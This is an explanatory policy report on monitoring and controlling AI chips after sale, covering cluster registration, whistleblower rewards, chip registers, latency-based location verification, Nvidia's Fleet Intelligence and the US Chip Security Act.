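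One of Rahman's suggestions is to register clusters according to their memory as well as their speed. The strictest proposal he considers would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster below that limit could still hold a large model. Rahman would add a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the combined memory of 16 H100s. To avoid registration, a developer would then have to train a smaller model or divide one model among several sites, which makes training less efficient. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden 10^25 FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

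He expects the rule to be a small burden because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory. The burden would be greater with newer hardware. Eight B300s are faster than 16 H100s and have more than 2,000 GB of memory, so a company that owned just one such server would have to register it.

Tracking chips would also help, because spreading a training run over many sites takes more chips in total. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, suggests locating a very large share of existing chips when an agreement begins, so that few remain available for a secret project.

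Forensic accounting could expose a large hidden run through its spending, since such a run requires purchases worth millions or even billions of dollars, along with buildings and staff. Auditors could examine a company suspected of making undisclosed purchases, much as investigators look for bank deposits split to avoid reporting requirements. They could also uncover split rentals, because a company's accounts may show payments to four GPU cloud providers when each provider knows only about its own. Audits would be less useful against a small project whose bills resemble those of any other software company.

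Relying on whistleblowers requires no new hardware. Rahman argues that a training run spread over hundreds of sites needs many more people to buy, install and repair equipment, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would create similar rewards for people who tell BIS about illegal chip exports. Rahman proposes also rewarding people who report unauthorised training.

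The argument is weaker for rented chips. The providers' technicians maintain them and have no reason to know that a customer is using several other clouds. The engineers who write the training software are the most likely to know, and there may be only a few of them. Rahman also expects rewards to have little effect on projects run by foreign governments, whose staff are harder to reach and may face severe punishment for speaking out.

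## Controls that follow a chip when it is resold

An owner that sells a chip can no longer check on the customer the way a rental provider can, and nobody else has to see the next transfer. The buyer can sell the chip again, send it abroad or use it privately, where rental rules don't apply.

US export law covers many resales, but BIS learns of one only if someone applies for a licence or reports it. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte said Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. A maker's sales records identify the first buyer, but not later owners or how the servers reached China.

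### The market for used GPUs

Cloud companies sell older GPUs when they need the space and electricity for newer ones. Insolvent companies sell GPUs to pay creditors. GPU clouds also often borrow against their hardware, and the lender can usually seize and sell it if the borrower defaults. CoreWeave, for example, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with H100s as collateral. Buyers include refurbishers, smaller GPU clouds, and universities and companies that want their own machines.

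Public data on these sales are thin, and prices for used servers are much harder to find than rental prices. Rents give a rough idea of what a used chip is worth. An H100 that its owner rents out 80% of the time at the October 2026 neocloud price earns:

8,760 hours × 0.8 × $2.74 ≈ $19,200 a year

The electricity would cost about $1,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, using CoreWeave's 2024 power figures. The owner also pays for the building, staff and repairs. For comparison, Megaspeed's imports averaged about $34,000 per GPU when new. An H100 is therefore still worth a lot several years after its release, and owners had little reason to sell in 2026, when rents for CoreWeave's older chips were rising. Resale controls would matter most if rents fell sharply, because more owners would then upgrade or go bankrupt and more lenders would seize chips.

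### Contracts, reports and registers

Five kinds of control could apply after the first sale.

| Control | Who must cooperate | What it can detect | What defeats it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Every seller in the chain | Nothing without an audit | One seller that leaves the terms out | In use |
| Transfer reports | Seller and buyer | Declared changes of owner | Silence or a false buyer | Partial duties in export rules |
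| Chip register | Makers, owners and inspectors | Chips missing from their recorded site | False entries without inspections | On paper |
| Location verification | Maker and current operator | Chips too far from where they should be | Going offline or faking the reply | In products, mostly voluntary |
| Expiring licences | Maker and licence issuer | Chips whose owner can't renew | Tampering with the chip | On paper |

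The simplest control is a contract in which the first buyer promises not to resell to restricted customers and to require the same promise from the next buyer. This works only if every reseller passes the promise on. In Impression Products v. Lexmark (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled that a maker can't use patent law to enforce such restrictions after selling a product. The maker can still sue a buyer that breaks its contract, but a later buyer that never signed one generally isn't bound by it. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a bankrupt seller. Makers have more influence over buyers that need repairs, software support or new chips.

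A legal duty to report transfers would apply regardless of these contracts. The seller would give the government the chips' serial numbers, the names of the buyer and its ultimate parent, and the chips' new location. The November 2026 rule comes close to this in five countries, where most transfers of advanced chips need a licence even if the chips stay in the country. Smugglers won't file reports, but the duty would make failing to report an offence and give honest refurbishers a document to ask for before they buy.

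A chip register would combine the reports into a record of who owns each chip and where it is. It would be most useful with inspections. Suppose an owner has registered 10,000 chips at one site and 500 of them are gone. An inspector who looks for 60 serial numbers chosen at random has this chance of finding at least one missing:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

If only 50 chips were gone, the chance would fall to 26%. The inspector also has to arrive with little warning, or the owner could borrow chips to stand in for the missing ones.

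Without a register, investigators lack a record of where chips are, as the Megaspeed case shows. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The listing makes it harder to supply Megaspeed with more American technology, but it doesn't show where to find the roughly 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia had not counted at Megaspeed's sites.

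### Locating a chip by timing a signal

Location verification can check a chip without sending anyone to the building. A trusted server, often called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, and the signal has to go both ways. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

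300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light is slower in glass, at about 200,000 km a second, so the limit through optical fibre is about 1,000 km.

| Time until the reply arrives | Farthest the chip can be | Farthest through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | 4,000 km |

The result is only a maximum distance to the chip. Cables rarely run in a straight line, and routers and the chip itself add delay, so a chip in the next building could also take 10 milliseconds to reply. The first limit is safer for enforcement because a radio link carries signals at almost the full speed of light.

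Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore at its nearest point. If a server in Singapore gets a genuine reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in mainland China, though it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds proves very little, since the chip might be in China or just on a congested network. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, because an operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows.

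Servers in several cities narrow the area, because the chip has to lie within the maximum distance from each. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Through fibre, an error of that size corresponds to only a third of a millisecond:

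2 × 32 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.00032 s

Data centres in Singapore and Johor can be less than 32 km apart, so the method might not show which country a chip is in. It also can't show who is renting the chip.

The secret key matters as much as the timing, because if someone copied it out of the chip, a computer in Singapore could reply in place of a chip in Shanghai. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, concedes that a software check is easier to fake than a hardware one. It argues that the check would still deter smugglers who want to fill a large data centre, because they would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. Smugglers could more easily keep the chips offline, which would raise suspicion only if someone was expecting the chips to reply.

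Companies have used similar methods for some time. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips and others in its data centres for security. This is easier than tracking resold chips, because Google controls the buildings and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's version is Fleet Intelligence, free software that it introduced in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server reads data about the GPUs and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The system also uses signal delay to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

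On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that neoclouds based outside the United States would have to use it, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or punish companies that ignore it. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

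The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, less than half the number at SpaceX's Colossus 1. It runs on H100-generation chips, but its signed proof of a chip's identity works only on Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin chips. The older GPUs that owners are most likely to resell therefore run the software without that proof.

Nvidia can require its own customers to use the tool, but a company that buys used chips from a failed neocloud has no contract with Nvidia and can remove the software. Korea JoongAng Daily cites a TechCrunch report that the tool sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't find smuggled chips on its own. That seems to conflict with TecnoAndroid's account, unless Nvidia hosts the service but only the customer can see the data. Either way, the software is much more useful for helping an honest operator show that its chips are in place than for finding chips that someone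 has taken.

### Licences that expire

A chip that needs regular permission to run would shift the burden to its owner, who would have to obtain a new licence every few months. A chip transferred without approval would eventually stop working. The buyer would need the issuer to renew the licence, so hiding a resale would bring no benefit.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which small security circuits on the chip hold a usage allowance that shrinks with each calculation. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Spreading 10,000 of them over an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would take up about 0.5% of the total:

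10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (80 × 10^9) = 0.005

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. With an allowance of that size, a stolen chip in constant use would stop after about three months, while a chip used lightly by its owner would last longer.

Another design puts a separate processor between the AI chip and everything connected to it, inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but an attacker would have to defeat only that one component, and nobody has published how much the design would slow the chip down. No working prototype of either design exists, according to an assessment that the paper cites. The paper also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have it.

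Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used to design chips, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). Foreign buyers would have to trust whoever issues the licences, because an issuer that can stop a smuggled chip can also stop a lawful one by mistake or for political reasons.

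### The Chip Security Act

Congress is closer to requiring location checks. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The most detailed later version is in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he proposed in June as an addition to the annual defence bill.

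That version would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report to Congress on possible methods, 270 days to propose rules and one year to finish them. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the requirement would start around the end of 2027. It would apply to data-centre AI chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Each would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether it has gone to a country under a US arms embargo. The department could accept:

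- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements by an American company, or another reliable one, that it still has all its chips
- timed signals to a trusted server
- other methods that give similar confidence.

The department could choose different methods for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, in effect a chip register, but the text doesn't require it to.

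Lawmakers later softened the bill. The original deadline was 180 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version from that July, would have made exporters report any credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. By June 2026 the bill only allowed the department to require reports, and only about chips that might have gone to a forbidden country, so the reports would not cover a resale between two Malaysian companies. The later text also drops an original plan to study ways to verify workloads and to limit what illegally acquired chips can do.

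In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random. The criticism is fair, because an owner who knows the inspection date can prepare for it. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes, since the department would have two years to assess them and two more to require them.

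The text deliberately exempts chips inside the United States and avoids directing the department to require kill switches or physical changes to chips. BIS could not turn off a chip even after discovering that it was in the wrong country.

### The defence bill in December 2026

The act is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last necessary approval on 3 December 2026. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the final talks, so the June text is probably a good guide. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and President Trump had to sign it.

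The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at about the Blackwell level. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a version in which it is permanent. As introduced, the bill would also have given Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Under the Match Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then impose controls on sales to China by those allies' companies. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own with a requirement to get US permission.

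The Chip Security Act is the only one of the three that deals mainly with chips after a lawful sale. The other two could make it more important, because tighter limits on direct sales and domestic production would raise what Chinese buyers will pay for diverted chips.

### Rewards for informants

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate but not the House, is separate from the defence bill. It would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their reports. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have 120 days to open a secure reporting site and would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days. Employers could not punish staff for lawful reports.

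US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal export. An informant who exposed a $100 million sale could receive between $20 million and $60 million if BIS imposed and collected the maximum fine. That might persuade a broker's accountant or a warehouse manager to come forward, and such people may be the only witnesses to a resale. But a shell company that has already moved its money abroad may pay no fine, in which case the informant would receive nothing.

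### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's location-check requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia staff told him in private technical talks, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but nobody has shown how well they work against an operator who is trying to cheat.

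Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that location features could introduce weaknesses that compromise the systems the chips run. The CAIS Action Fund replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, so software could add location to the same data. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because an operator can keep temperature readings inside its own network, while a timed signal has to reach an outside server. For data centres that stay offline, the bill offers inspections instead. These avoid the new weakness, but Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that CSET found timed signals to be the cheapest option.

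Foreign customers may also object to chips that report to an American agency. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, citing US lawmakers' calls for tracking. Buyers in friendly countries have complaints too. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a base in Malaysia, who said the new rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and burdened customers who had already passed background checks. He would still install the software if it helped them get approval. Huizenga's text aims for that exchange by calling for the department to recommend looser export limits for chips with security mechanisms. Without faster approvals in return, customers would have more reason to consider Chinese chips once those are good enough.

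Chips already sold are the hardest problem. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Software can add location checks to some of these chips, but only if the owner installs it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, and the holders of those chips won't install it. Under the June wording, the requirement would apply to an older chip abroad when its owner sold it, because the sale is a transfer within a country. A lawful second-hand buyer in Malaysia might then insist on an inspection or a location check before paying, but a chip that stayed with its first owner would not need either.

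Chips sold before the requirement takes effect will become less important as companies install newer ones. If the world's total computing power triples each year, they would make up at most a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. The older chips would matter for longer to anyone who only wants to run a finished model, since one old server can be enough.
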